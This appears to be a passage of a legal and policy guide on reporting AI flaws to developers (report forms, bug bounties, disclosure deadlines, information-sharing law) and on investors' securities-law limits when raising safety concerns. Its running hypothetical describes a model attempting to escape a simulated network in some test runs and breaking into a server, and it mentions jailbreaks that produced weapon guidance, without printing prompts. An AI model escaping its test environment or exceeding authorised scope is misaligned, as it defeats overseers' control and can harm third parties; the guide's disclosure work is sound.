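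She can write to the developer the same day. Before she describes her jailbreak prompts, she should check whether the developer has a safe harbor, whether it covers model behaviour as well as security, and who decides what counts as good faith. If the developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and lists the public model as open to testing, she can describe her method in full with little fear of a lawsuit. If its policy covers only security research, she can send the notes and the location of the password at once, and ask for written confirmation that her tests were authorised before she sends the prompts. The developer then has the urgent part of the warning on Wednesday, whether or not its lawyers confirm that the tests were authorised.

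If the developer closes the researcher's account anyway, she should appeal and ask for permission to continue. Opening a second account under another name would give the developer a stronger claim against her than anything she has done so far.

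## How a flaw report is sent, handled and shared

The independent researcher in the hypothetical case found that the developer's public model tried to leave a simulated network in four of twenty runs. Getting a developer to act on such a finding usually starts with a flaw report, which is a structured account of a fault in an AI system, sent to whoever can fix it.

AI developers took most of their procedure for handling flaw reports from computer security. Software companies have long practised coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. Before publication, the company acknowledges the report, decides whether it is valid and how urgent it is (triage), fixes the flaw and lets someone retest it. This process works less well for a model that misbehaves only some of the time, such as one time in five, than for a security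 flaw in a program, where it works well.

### The report form

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard form in the paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe its main fields:

- the system that has the flaw
- timestamps
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
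- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
- for flaws in a model's output, statistics on how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts

The researcher should give the exact version of the model she tested, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. If the developer's published rules require its agents to stay within their authorised scope, she can cite the rule in the policy field instead of having to argue that leaving a network is bad.

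Ordinary bug reports rarely need the statistics. She observed a rate of 20% in twenty runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44% (a 95% confidence interval). Forty attempts in two hundred runs would narrow that to about 15% to 26%. She may decide against running so many, since each run breaks the terms of service again. In that case, she should report the raw counts and explain what she counted as an attempt to leave.

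### Where to send it

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting faults. Only 8% of companies that provide the underlying models lacked one.

Many existing channels exclude the faults that safety researchers find. Policies accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a model, 71% of the time, but accepted jailbreaks only 27% of the time and hallucinations 17%. Yet most of the real incidents in the study involved harmful content.

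OpenAI and Anthropic now run several bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. In March 2026, OpenAI opened one for safety faults that don't count as security holes (OpenAI, 2026), with a top reward of $7,500 according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It made its private biology bounty permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a security bounty on HackerOne and another bounty for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a third Anthropic channel, for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Claude Fable 5 model.

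| Channel | Scope | Payment | Confidentiality | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Harmful actions by agents, hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information | Up to $7,500 | Announcement mentions no NDA | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | $50,000; less for partial success | NDA covers prompts, outputs, findings and messages | Other harms |
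| Anthropic security bounty | Faults in infrastructure and code | Varies | No disclosure until Anthropic confirms in writing | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threat information | Up to $35,000 | NDA covers even fixed jailbreaks | Ordinary security holes |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA; publication once timing is coordinated | Other harms |

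The two programmes that pay most also have the strictest secrecy rules. Both require an application and an NDA. Anthropic's terms let the company publish whatever participants submit, but participants need its consent to discuss their own jailbreaks. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak and won't sign the NDA can email Anthropic's address for model safety problems, but the security bounty's promises may not apply to that email.

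Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber channel to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 days after its launch. This explanation may be a little unfair. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. That is a good reason to keep the outputs secret indefinitely, but not to hide that a jailbreak existed.

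Other developers offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that such faults need long-term work and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method.

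The researcher used jailbreak prompts, so a busy reviewer might close her report as out of scope. She should present the attempt to leave the network as the flaw and the prompts as the way to reproduce it. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, accepts a report of harmful actions by its agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. She should report the exposed password separately to the security team.

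### How OpenAI handled the ChatGPT Agent report

CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is probably the best-known private warning that worked. OpenAI had given CAISI's staff early access, which helped them understand the product's design. They later attacked the released version and found two flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and produced a working demonstration. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

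This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to publicise a quick fix. CAISI also had advantages that most reporters lack, including an existing partnership with the company. But Zenity, a private security company, got a similar response in 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity reported a flaw in OpenAI's agent products on June 4, and OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw by June 8.

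According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the two underlying flaws when it had a working attack. An earlier report would have given OpenAI more time to fix them, but whoever triaged it might have rated the flaws minor. Someone who has found flaws but no working attack can report them immediately, say that no attack is known yet, and follow up.

CAISI's attack worked about half the time. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened eight months later requires third-party hijacking attacks to work at least 50% of the time, so an outsider's report of a slightly less reliable version could have been ineligible. The threshold keeps triagers from spending time on flukes, but attackers can try more than once. If an attack works one time in three, five independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

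### When is a behavioural flaw fixed?

A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and the developer may be unable to identify a single cause. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter, change the product around the model or ban the accounts of people who exploit the flaw. Each of these makes the behaviour rarer or harder to produce but usually doesn't rule it out.

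In one example, UK AISI staff began searching in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards, meeting the company about once a week. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the programs that screen prompts and answers. UK AISI then attacked the new version. By the end, it considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but they took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

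Retesting also requires more care than it does for ordinary software. Suppose the developer says it has fixed the flaw the researcher reported, and she sees no attempts to leave the network in twenty new runs. If the true rate were still 20%, she would get that result only about 1% of the time, so something has probably changed. But if a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of fifty, a tester would see twenty clean conversations about two-thirds of the time even without a fix. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean runs. Some of them should use new wording, in case the developer has blocked only the prompts in the report.

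Reporters and developers may also disagree about how severe a flaw is. Developers usually grade reports themselves, often against a rubric that outsiders can't see, and they have a reason to grade leniently. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments can describe them consistently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let a reporter appeal to an independent expert. That seems worthwhile for the most serious reports but too expensive for minor ones.

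### Telling the other developers

Many behavioural flaws affect several companies' models because the companies train them in similar ways, so a report to only one developer leaves the others exposed. If that developer fixes the flaw and announces it, attackers may learn what to try on the other companies' models.

A researcher who hasn't signed an NDA can write to every affected developer. Anthropic's security policy and cyber jailbreak channel both expressly allow researchers to report similar flaws to other companies. But the NDA for its biology bounty, taken literally, forbids participants from telling OpenAI that the same jailbreak works on OpenAI's model. Anyone thinking of joining such a programme should ask for an exception in writing before submitting a jailbreak that might work elsewhere. According to Quartz (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that "no entity should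 be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

Writing to everyone separately is tedious, and the researcher may not know which products contain the model. Longpre and his co-authors therefore proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers and government agencies, and set a date for publication. Some of the same people have since built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool. The paper *FLARE-AI* drew on 12 existing reporting systems and input from 49 experts. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that one report should reach everyone who needs it. But when they released the tool in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

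One place the tool can send reports is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has reported software flaws to affected companies since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for security vulnerabilities. CERT/CC is the best existing choice for reporting a hijacked agent sold by several companies. It's less suited to a model that encourages self-harm, because the CVE system covers weaknesses that compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

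Developers can also tell each other about flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An outsider who reports a flaw can ask a member to pass on the warning but may have no way to check that it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

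### Antitrust law and the 2015 information-sharing act

Competitors who exchange information have to consider antitrust law, since section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a jailbreak and its fix is unlikely to violate the Act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

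The antitrust risk grows when developers move from discussing the flaw to discussing their businesses. If two of them find that their unreleased models share a dangerous fault and agree to postpone both launches, they have agreed on when to compete. Even if their motive is admirable, a court could still ask whether the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. An outside researcher who passes each company's launch plans to the other could be drawn into the same dispute. The researcher can avoid this by sending each developer the same technical report and leaving out the others' plans.

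The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection for some exchanges by shielding companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists its other protections, which include an antitrust exemption, preservation of attorney-client privilege and confidential treatment of business information given to the government. These other protections cover individual researchers as well as companies. Anyone sharing must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat, so a report about the logistics company's server should not include its customer records.

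The act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February extension left these definitions unchanged. Broadly, an indicator is information needed to describe a threat to the security of computers or the data on them. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent would easily qualify, since they let an attacker take control of a user's session. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent probably wouldn't, because it endangers people without compromising a computer. The statute also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and many jailbreaks do no more than that. The researcher's finding is a closer case, since a model that leaves its network may break into someone else's.

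The act also doesn't release anyone from an NDA. It expressly leaves private contracts and terms of service in force, so an evaluator commissioned by one developer can't rely on the act for protection when warning another developer about the first one's model.

The act's future is also uncertain. It originally expired on September 30, 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it has lapsed twice since, and Congress revived it for a short period each time. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) gives the current expiry date as December 11, 2026. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate's version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long extension to include free-speech provisions.

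In February, Congress made its extension retroactive to the original expiry date, but a company deciding whether to share during a gap can't count on Congress doing that again. Even the House bill may do little to protect the sharing of behavioural flaws. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the bill would define AI in the statute and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Developers sharing a biological jailbreak would still depend on ordinary antitrust law and on their contracts with each other.

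### Silence and publication deadlines

Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Silence like this may mean that nobody reads the inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it may also reflect lawyers' fear of creating a record that an injured person could later use to prove negligence.

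A reporter who gets no reply can first try another channel at the same company, since safety and security teams often have separate inboxes. Anthropic promises in its security policy to acknowledge reports within three business days, so a reporter can reasonably send a reminder after that. If neither works, CERT/CC may be able to reach someone at the company, and some concerns belong with a regulator. The reporter can also announce a publication date.

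Security researchers set publication deadlines because companies otherwise have little reason to hurry. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the company, whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or sooner if a fix comes out. Anthropic gives no such date to outsiders who report flaws in its own systems.

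Deadlines often run out before a fix is ready. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. But finding flaws with AI is now much faster than repairing them, and volunteer maintainers have limited time for repairs, whatever the deadline.

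Publishing an unfixed software flaw lets users protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature. But users can do nothing about a jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's servers, so publishing it in full helps attackers immediately and benefits everyone else only if it embarrasses the developer into acting. Even that benefit is limited with an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

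A reporter should usually publish details of a dangerous behavioural flaw in two stages. When the deadline passes, she can reveal which model has the flaw, how often it appears, when she reported it and how the developer replied. She should withhold the prompts and harmful outputs until the flaw is fixed, and perhaps permanently if the outputs would help someone build a weapon. Readers will have to take more on trust, though an independent expert could check the withheld evidence.

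Announcing a deadline also has legal risks. Anthropic's safe harbor excludes reports that involve conditions or threats. A reporter who publishes before the company agrees may also lose its promise not to sue, because that promise depends on following the disclosure policy. She can reduce the risk by giving the deadline in her first message, explaining that setting one is her standard practice, and offering to extend it if the developer shows progress.

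In the hypothetical case, the new model comes out in six weeks, so both a 45-day and a 90-day deadline would expire after the launch. The developer has announced the release month, so the researcher can ask it to tell her before that month begins whether it has tested the new model for the same behaviour. She can still keep the 90-day deadline for publishing her method.

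## Investors, selective disclosure and insider trading

An investor worried about a developer's safety practices rarely has a technical flaw or jailbreak to report, so the legal worry is usually securities law. The main concern is Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. It restricts what a listed company tells selected investors but doesn't limit what investors tell the company, although people often mistake it for a ban on private conversations between them.

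A fund manager can therefore write to a listed developer about safety concerns, however alarming, without breaching the rule. But a reply candid enough to be useful may contain information other shareholders don't have. The company may then have to publish that information, and the fund may have to stop trading the developer's shares.

### Which developers have listed

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), went public in June 2026, five months before Anthropic, and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was therefore the first frontier AI company to go public only if SpaceX is not counted as one. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, went public many years ago. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in September that it would not rush to go public, according to Estrada's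 *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026).

Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders can't sell their shares yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports lock-ups of up to 180 days for most of them, and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone holding more than 0.5%. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. Over the coming year, many people with knowledge of Anthropic's models will be deciding when to sell.

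### How Regulation FD works

The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) covers companies that have registered securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, as companies listed on a US exchange do. It also covers companies that must file reports under section 15(d), so an unlisted developer may still be covered. Foreign private issuers, which include many foreign companies with American shareholders, are exempt.

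Only certain people speak for the company under the rule: its directors, executive officers, investor-relations and public-relations officers, and any other employee or agent who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. A safety engineer who mentions a delayed launch at a dinner is usually not one of them, so the company would not have to publish what the engineer said. An investor who traded on it could still be in serious legal trouble. A head of safety who starts attending investor meetings regularly may become a covered speaker without noticing. Even these people do not speak for the company when they disclose information in breach of a duty of trust to it.

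The rule also applies only to disclosures to certain recipients: brokers and dealers, investment advisers, large institutional managers, investment funds (including many private ones), people associated with any of these, and any other shareholder who could foreseeably trade on the information. Evaluators, journalists and government agencies are not on the list. A developer can therefore tell a commissioned evaluator that a launch will be delayed without telling the public, unless the evaluator also holds shares and seems likely to trade them.

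When a covered speaker gives a covered recipient material nonpublic information, the company must publish it. How quickly depends on whether the disclosure was "intentional", meaning that the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic. It doesn't matter whether the speaker planned to mention it. If the disclosure was intentional, the company must publish the information at the same time as the speaker discloses it.

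If a company discloses information unintentionally, it must publish that information as soon as reasonably practicable after a senior official realises what happened, and no later than 24 hours after that or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever comes later. If an investor-relations officer reveals something at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday and immediately realises its importance, the deadline is 3 p.m. on Wednesday. If this happens at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline is when the market opens on Monday, because the 24 hours end on Saturday.

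Companies usually publish by filing a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for important events between regular reports. They can instead use another method reasonably designed to reach the public broadly, such as a widely distributed press release. An unannounced change to a safety page on the company's website probably wouldn't be enough.

*General rule regarding selective disclosure* (eCFR, the government's online copy, current to July 2026) has two exceptions that matter for private warnings. It exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence, such as its lawyers and accountants, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A commissioned evaluator with an NDA would come within the second exception even if it owned shares. A further exception for certain communications about a registered share offering doesn't cover an ordinary meeting a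 year after the company lists.

The duty to publish falls on the company, so a fund manager doesn't breach Regulation FD by listening. Under the rule, failing to make a disclosure required only by Regulation FD also doesn't count as fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Shareholders who heard the news late therefore can't sue for fraud over that failure alone, and enforcement falls mainly to the SEC.

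### Is a safety problem material?

A three-month delay to an announced product is easy to classify, at least for a developer that earns most of its money from its latest models. Safety problems are harder, because the same fault can be trivial or very expensive depending on its consequences. A jailbreak that the developer fixes in a day would rarely change an investor's decision to buy shares. A model that breaks into another company's server could lead to a lawsuit, a regulator's investigation or a postponed launch, and investors would want to know about any of those.

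The number of people harmed by a flaw is a poor guide to how much it matters to investors. An investor might ignore a flaw that causes a model to give thousands of users slightly bad medical advice, but sell immediately after hearing that a harmless test failure had upset the company's largest customer. A developer's lawyers and its safety team may therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same incident is important.

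Lawyers tend to resolve such doubts by saying nothing. But a developer that tells investors "Regulation FD prevents us from discussing safety" is giving an incomplete answer. It can discuss anything it has already published, and it can explain how its safety process works if the explanation contains nothing material. It can also share more under a confidentiality agreement or publish the answer.

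### The fund manager and the chief financial officer

In the hypothetical case, a fund manager hears a conference rumour about a failed test and writes to the developer's chief financial officer to ask what controls the company has. He could add that he considers the controls inadequate, that the company should postpone its new model, and that he wants the board to see his letter. Regulation FD does not apply to any of this, because the information is going to the company. But the letter puts the company on notice of the concern, which may matter if somebody later sues.

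Suppose the officer replies that the company tests its models in isolated environments, has a published policy of sending reports of out-of-scope actions to a board committee, and doesn't comment on individual tests. That reply is safe under Regulation FD because it adds nothing material to what the company has published.

The officer should describe the policy without vouching that staff follow it. In this case they didn't, since an engineer closed the entry about Monday's break-in and the committee never heard of it. If the officer writes to an investor that every such incident reaches the board, that false assurance raises the risk of a fraud claim, which is separate from Regulation FD.

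The manager might then ask whether the launch is still on schedule for the month the company has announced. The SEC's staff say a company can privately confirm a forecast it has already made public, but must consider whether doing so conveys anything new and material. That may depend on how much time has passed since the forecast. Soon after rumours of a failed test, even "yes, still on schedule" could give the manager information the market doesn't have. If an officer has always answered the question before, declining to answer it reveals nearly as much.

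The officer in the hypothetical went further by telephoning the manager to say that a model had got out of a test and that the release would probably slip by three months. He is an executive officer, the manager works for an investment fund, and the company had not announced the delay. The officer must have known that, and he would struggle to argue that he didn't realise a three-month delay was important. The disclosure was therefore almost certainly intentional, and the company should have published the news at the same time as the call.

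It should now publish immediately. If the escape is also material, announcing only the delay would leave the fund knowing more than other investors.

Before the call, the officer had three lawful choices:

- **Decline to answer.** This costs nothing legally, but the manager learns nothing about whether anyone has fixed the problem, and may reasonably suspect the worst.
- **Ask for a confidentiality agreement.** The officer can then speak freely. Regulation FD requires the manager to agree only to keep the information confidential, but a fund that signed and then traded would be inviting an insider trading case, so it should stop trading too.
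- **Publish first.** The company announces the delay and its cause, and afterwards the officer can discuss both with anyone.

A fund should think carefully before signing a confidentiality agreement, because if the developer doesn't disclose the delay for two months, the fund can't safely sell during that time, even if its clients ask for their money back. The manager should ask for a date by which the company will either publish the information or confirm that it is no longer material. Signing may be impractical for an index fund that has to trade almost daily. Publication is usually best for safety too, since customers and other developers learn about the problem at the same time as the fund.

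The manager signed nothing before the call and has not traded since. He should tell his compliance staff what he heard, keep a note of the conversation and not trade the shares until the company publishes the information. Signing a confidentiality agreement afterwards might help limit the damage, but the exception reads most naturally as covering someone who agrees before hearing the information. A developer whose shares trade in the EU would also have to check its reply against the Market Abuse Regulation.

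### Insider trading and tipping

Regulation FD governs the company's disclosure. Evaluators and employees, as well as investors, can be liable under insider trading law for what they do with the information afterwards.

No American statute fully defines insider trading. Courts developed the ban mainly from the general law against securities fraud, and liability depends on the breach of a duty. In the classic case, an executive sells shares in his own company before it announces bad news. An outsider can be liable for misappropriation, which means secretly trading on information that someone entrusted to her. According to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, a California trial court required the SEC to show that the defendant knowingly misappropriated the information to trade on it, breaching a duty of trust and confidence to its source. The SEC did not have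 to prove that he knew his employer's rules prohibited the trades.

Tipping means passing the information to someone else who trades. Suppose the fund manager heard the conference rumour from an employee of the nonprofit that ran the test. She would have breached her NDA by telling him, and if he sold shares because of the rumour, investigators would want to know what each of them knew and why she told him. The manager should find out where the rumour came from before he trades on it, even though he has not yet spoken to the company.

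Family conversations carry the same risk. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*, the release that adopted Regulation FD, also set out when a breach of trust within a family can lead to liability for misappropriation. An evaluator who complains to family about a terrible week of testing should not name the company whose launch is now in doubt.

The ban covers shares in private companies because fraud law applies to private sales too. OpenAI's shares have no public price, but a holder can still sell them to a buyer who knows less. An evaluator who learned that OpenAI was about to cancel a major release and sold OpenAI shares before the news came out would be exploiting the same advantage as someone who sold Anthropic shares on Nasdaq with similar inside knowledge. The buyer might be worse off than a buyer on an exchange, because private companies publish less.

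The independent researcher is in a better position because she found the flaw by testing a public model with an ordinary account. Nobody entrusted her with confidential information, so she has no obvious duty to the developer that a trade would breach. She would acquire one if the developer later shared details on condition that she keep them confidential. Betting against the developer's shares before reporting the flaw would also be a bad idea because safe harbors protect good-faith research, and a developer would argue that someone who profits from its falling share price was acting in bad faith.

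### Trading in another company's shares

An evaluator who avoids her client's shares may still be accused of insider trading if she buys a different company's, as happened in *SEC v. Panuwat*. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the biopharmaceutical company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation and bought options on shares in Incyte, another company in the same field. He had no inside information about Incyte. The SEC argued that the news about Medivation was also material to Incyte, because investors would expect similar companies to become more valuable. Lawyers call this kind of trading "shadow trading".

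The SEC sued Panuwat in 2021, and a jury found him liable in April 2024. Proskauer, a law firm, describes three sources of his duty to Medivation: the company's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement in which he promised not to use the company's information for his own benefit, and the general duty of an employee who receives confidential information. According to Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case*, Judge William Orrick upheld the verdict on September 9, 2024, and imposed the maximum penalty.

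Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, as The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* (2025) points out. Three judges heard the case on June 11, 2026, and no ruling has been reported since.

Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that at the hearing, Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy" and its reading of Medivation's policy a stretch. The policy barred trading in shares of "another publicly traded company", then listed competitors, suppliers and partners, among others. Panuwat says the list was complete and did not cover Incyte, whose drugs treated different cancers. The trial court had decided that the list only gave examples. Judge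 Jacqueline Nguyen, on the other hand, thought the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing". Akin expects even VanDyke's criticisms would at most get Panuwat a new trial.

Panuwat's confidentiality agreement is the most relevant part of the case for evaluators, because many of them have signed something similar. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 allow evaluators to use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Buying shares based on that information is a different use. Even if the Ninth Circuit rejects the SEC's reading of Medivation's insider trading policy, an evaluator bound by such a clause would struggle to argue that she had never agreed to limit how she used OpenAI's information.

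She could still argue that the information wasn't material to the other company. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If bad news about a model knocked 10% off Anthropic's shares, Amazon and Google would each lose more than $10 billion on paper. Even that might not change a reasonable investor's view of a company as large as Amazon. The argument would be much weaker if the other company were a small supplier that depended on Anthropic for most of its sales.

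Evaluation organisations can avoid most of these questions with a clear written policy. Given the dispute over Medivation's list, the policy should probably name the companies whose shares staff may not trade and state that the names are examples. The list should include developers, their main shareholders and suppliers, and close competitors. Broad index funds are a sensible exception. METR's warning to its staff about prediction markets deals with much the same problem.

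### When pressing management costs a large holder its short form

A shareholder who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares normally has to report the holding to the SEC on Schedule 13D. Passive investors can use the shorter Schedule 13G if they certify that they do not hold the shares for the purpose, or with the effect, of changing or influencing control of the company. Large fund managers with stakes in hundreds of companies rely on Schedule 13G, partly because of the cost of filing Schedule 13D and partly because filing it makes them look like activists.

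The fund in the hypothetical case owns 2%, so it files neither form and can press the developer as hard as it likes without risk under these rules. The problem affects larger investors, who have the most influence.

On February 11, 2025, SEC staff narrowed what shareholders could do while filing the short-form Schedule 13G. Under the earlier guidance, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G*, a shareholder lost the right to use the short form by calling for actions such as a sale of the company, a restructuring or a contested election of directors. Under the new guidance, a shareholder may discuss its views with management and explain how they may affect its vote, but it may lose that right if it presses for specific measures, including ordinary policy changes.

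*New CDI Jeopardizes 13G Eligibility for Investors “Influencing” Through Director Votes* (2025) notes that the guidance also ties "control" to an existing SEC definition. That definition concerns the power to direct a company's management and policies, which helps explain how a demand about safety testing could relate to control.

Some institutions reacted by cancelling or postponing meetings, and others attended but only listened, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement*. In September 2026, the staff clarified that a short-form filer doesn't lose its status merely by accepting the company's invitation to discuss its votes, sharing its views with someone soliciting votes, or asking the company to clarify its public statements. The February guidance remained in place.

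Applied to AI safety, the guidance gives roughly these results for a fund with 6% of a listed developer:

| What the fund does | Likely effect on the short form |
|---|---|
| Asks the developer to clarify a published safety commitment | Keeps it |
| Explains, at the developer's request, why it voted against a director | Keeps it |
| Says that weak testing worries it and could affect its vote | Keeps it, if it stops there |
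| Says it will oppose the directors unless the developer postpones a model | Probably loses it |

On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its work on AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A fund invested in Anthropic can ask how the company measures that confidence and who decides when it has enough. Both are requests to clarify a public statement, so neither should by itself disqualify the fund from using the short form.

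Explaining a vote can be hard to distinguish from threatening one. Gibson Dunn's examples of pressure include "implicitly" making support for directors depend on specific action on a social or political issue. A manager who says he would find it hard to support the board if testing doesn't improve may believe he is explaining his views, while the company's lawyer takes it as a condition. A record of who asked for the meeting and what was on the agenda helps, because SEC staff give weight to whether the company invited the discussion.

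A fund that does cross that line has to withdraw the demand or file the long form, Schedule 13D. An investor that considers the danger serious should be willing to file. But the filing is public, so the market would learn that a large shareholder was seeking influence, and a concern the fund had wanted to raise privately would soon attract attention. Funds should check the current guidance before a difficult meeting. The SEC's page of staff interpretations on these schedules carries an update dated November 17, 2026.

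### Investors who raise a concern together

Several investors may be more persuasive than one, but if they form a "group", they have to add up their holdings. Broadly, shareholders form a group when they agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares.

Suppose the 2% fund works with an index fund that owns 4%. Neither has to report alone, but if they form a group, they own 6% between them and have to file. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation, a group can use Schedule 13G only if every member qualifies for it. If the smaller fund has been demanding that the developer postpone its model, the index fund could therefore have to file a Schedule 13D.

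Investors can still talk to each other. Gibson Dunn explains that, under the SEC's 2023 guidance, certain discussions between shareholders don't by themselves create a group. Two managers can discuss a developer's published safety policy and each write their own letter. The risk of forming a group rises when they agree on how to vote or divide the work of pressing the board. A joint letter with a shared threat would also make it harder to keep their passive status.

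They should also avoid exchanging inside information. If the hypothetical fund's manager asks the index fund to support his letter and mentions that the launch will be three months late, he has passed on what the officer should not have told him. He can describe his concerns about testing without mentioning the delay.

### Investors in unlisted developers

Regulation FD doesn't apply to a private developer such as OpenAI as long as it has not registered its shares and has no duty to file reports, so its management can tell one investor about a safety problem without telling the rest. Whether an investor can insist on being told depends mainly on the investment contract.

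An information right is a contractual right to receive specified documents or updates. An investor who cares about safety should have the contract name safety information specifically, because a right to financial statements may not cover a report that a model broke out of a test environment. The clause could require the developer to notify the investor within a few days of any serious incident or any evaluator's objection to a release. The developer will want confidentiality in return, so the investor will again face limits on trading and on warning anyone else.

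A board seat gives more direct access. A director can ask management why an incident never reached the safety committee and raise it at the next board meeting without going through investor relations. But she owes duties to the company, so she may not be free to tell the fund that nominated her everything she hears. An observer attends board meetings without a vote. She can warn the directors in person, but her contract may let the company exclude her from sensitive discussions, and its lawyers would want to do so when discussing a safety incident that may lead to a lawsuit.

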